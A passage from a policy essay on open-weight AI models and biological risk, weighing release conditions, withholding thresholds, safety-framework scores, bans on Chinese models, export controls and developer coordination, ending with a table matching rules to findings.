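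For biology, the developer needs to tie release to a condition that others can check, rather than to a date. "When society is prepared" is too vague, because a developer could use it to justify publishing tomorrow or never. A condition such as "when every seller of synthetic DNA in the main markets screens its orders" would be better, because inspectors could verify it. Such screening would leave a lone attacker with fewer ways to get materials, whichever model he used. But a developer can do little to bring the condition about, and waiting protects nobody once a rival publishes a similar model.

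### Withholding models above a threshold

The strictest rule for developers is never to publish a model above some level of danger. The argument supports this rule only if all five premises hold at that level. The rule also gives up the benefits of publishing any model above that level, including some of the safety research on which Greenblatt's case for openness depends.

Meta adopted a version of this rule in February 2025, when it published a framework committing it not to release a model that would significantly help someone bring about a catastrophic outcome. Such promises are only loosely binding. Özcan and colleagues note that when Meta released its most advanced open models in 2025, it published no assessment of them against the framework.

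*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere lowest at 8, and the median was 18. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development. Several also measure risk against what competitors have released, so standards could slip across the industry without any company breaking its commitments. The scores cover written commitments, and a company's conduct may be better or worse.

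California now requires large developers to publish such frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million per violation. But a vague framework is hard to violate, so the law may encourage developers to write vague ones.

A useful threshold would be a specific result. For example, a rule might forbid publishing a model's weights if the model, with its safeguards removed, raised the share of science graduates who could make a virus by ten percentage points, the gain in Righetti's scenario. Testing that directly would take another trial like Active Site's, so in practice developers would need a cheaper test that predicts the trial's result. Nobody has yet shown that a written test predicts it.

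An American law against publishing dangerous weights would also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing scheme should include speech protections either way. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* instead proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights, on the grounds that Chinese developers have become the default choice worldwide.

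### Banning foreign models

After Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, the Trump administration considered acting against Chinese open models. Lawfare describes three possibilities. The government could put Moonshot on the Entity List, which restricts a foreign company's trade with the United States. It could make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Or it could impose sanctions, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said were "on the table".

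By mid-October, the government had taken none of the harsher measures. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that it had neither listed the Chinese developers nor imposed a general ban, and was turning to narrower steps, such as bans on government purchases. Meanwhile, American companies were making their models harder to copy by distillation.

The argument about lone attackers supports a ban on use only with the added premise that an attacker would obey the ban or lose access because of it. A rule about software licences won't deter someone planning a mass killing, and he can download a copy of the model from abroad or get one from a friend. As Amodei argued in July, the people who would comply are legitimate businesses. They would pay more for other models, and some would lose a tool for defence, as Hugging Face would have lost GLM-5.2.

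Liability for hosting would hinder a lone attacker slightly more. If American hosts stopped offering a model as large as Kimi K3, an attacker would have to set it up on rented servers or find a foreign host. A purchasing ban would barely affect lone attackers, though it may make sense as protection against espionage.

*Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, a policy paper on open models and biological risk, makes the more careful case for restriction. Nearly all its proposed measures would apply only if the American government concluded that open models posed an unacceptable risk, for instance after standard tests of dangerous abilities. Evidence would therefore come before a ban, but this doesn't solve the problem of copies already downloaded.

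### What export controls can reach

Export controls are the strongest tool the US government has used so far. One such control, an order of 12 June 2026, led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only "at the right chokepoints".

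A government can apply export controls to weights that a company keeps on its own servers, but once the weights are public, there is no exporter to license. American export law generally exempts technology that anyone can freely obtain. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 covered the weights of the largest closed models but exempted published weights. The government never enforced that rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*.

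Chips are easier to control because they are physical and few companies make them. The 16 November regulation that rescinded the Diffusion Rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that would give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* explains that the rule is mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around limits on chip sales by renting computers in other countries. The rule takes effect when the Federal Register publishes it, and comments are open for 60 days after that, so its final form is not yet settled in December 2026.

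Such a rule might slow the training of the next Chinese model, but it does not stop anyone from running one that has already been released. Kimi K3 fits on about 24 data-centre chips when compressed, roughly a thirtieth of the limit, and the limit applies to companies from certain countries rather than to individuals. Just Security also accepts that export controls may cause delay, but argues that they are unlikely to succeed once open releases have spread innovation around the world.

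### When other developers publish

The day after the June order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use it, and advertised access without borders. Lawfare calls this the market's reply. The timing was probably luck, since a company can't prepare such a release in a day. GLM-5.2 was months behind Anthropic's best models, but a customer cut off by one government could switch to it. A day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own model, built on Alibaba's Qwen.

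An attacker needs only one developer to publish a dangerous model, so partial agreement to withhold such models is much less useful than in most areas of policy. The air gets cleaner even if only half the world's power stations cut their emissions, but an attacker loses nothing if nine out of ten developers withhold a dangerous model and the tenth publishes an equal one. Suppose ten developers can each build such a model and each is 90 per cent likely to withhold it. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten withhold it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent.

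One country can still delay the release of a model's weights when its developers are ahead. If only American companies can build a model, their decision to withhold the weights is effective until someone else catches up, which recently has taken between four months and a little over a year. A longer delay requires an agreement that includes China and a way to verify it. The voluntary American review does not cover Chinese developers, and the European rules bind only companies that want to do business in Europe.

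### Matching the rule to the findings

The choice between these rules depends mostly on how much a model helps beginners, whether an equally useful open model is already public, and whether defenders can respond quickly. In the table, "strong" uplift means enough help to increase the number of capable attackers several times over. An open model counts as equal only if it is as good at the dangerous task after similar modification and as easy for one person to run. Defence counts as fast if it can catch up within the few months that a lead usually lasts. No combination of these findings supports a ban on using foreign models as a measure against lone attackers, because they are the users a ban is least likely to stop.

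| Help to beginners | Equal open model already public? | Defence | Rule the findings would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Yes | Fast | Publish freely |
| Weak | Yes | Slow | Publish after a brief comparison with the existing model |
| Weak | No | Fast | Publish after testing |
| Weak | No | Slow | Publish after testing, including tests of help to experts, and leave out dangerous knowledge that few users need |
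| Strong | Yes | Fast | Publish after testing for any new danger, and fix the weaknesses that the existing model exposes |
| Strong | Yes | Slow | Publish only if tests show no added danger, leave the knowledge out, and put most of the effort into defences |
| Strong | No | Fast | Give defenders access first, and publish when they have caught up |
| Strong | No | Slow | Do not publish, offer vetted access through a service, and seek an agreement that binds other countries' developers |
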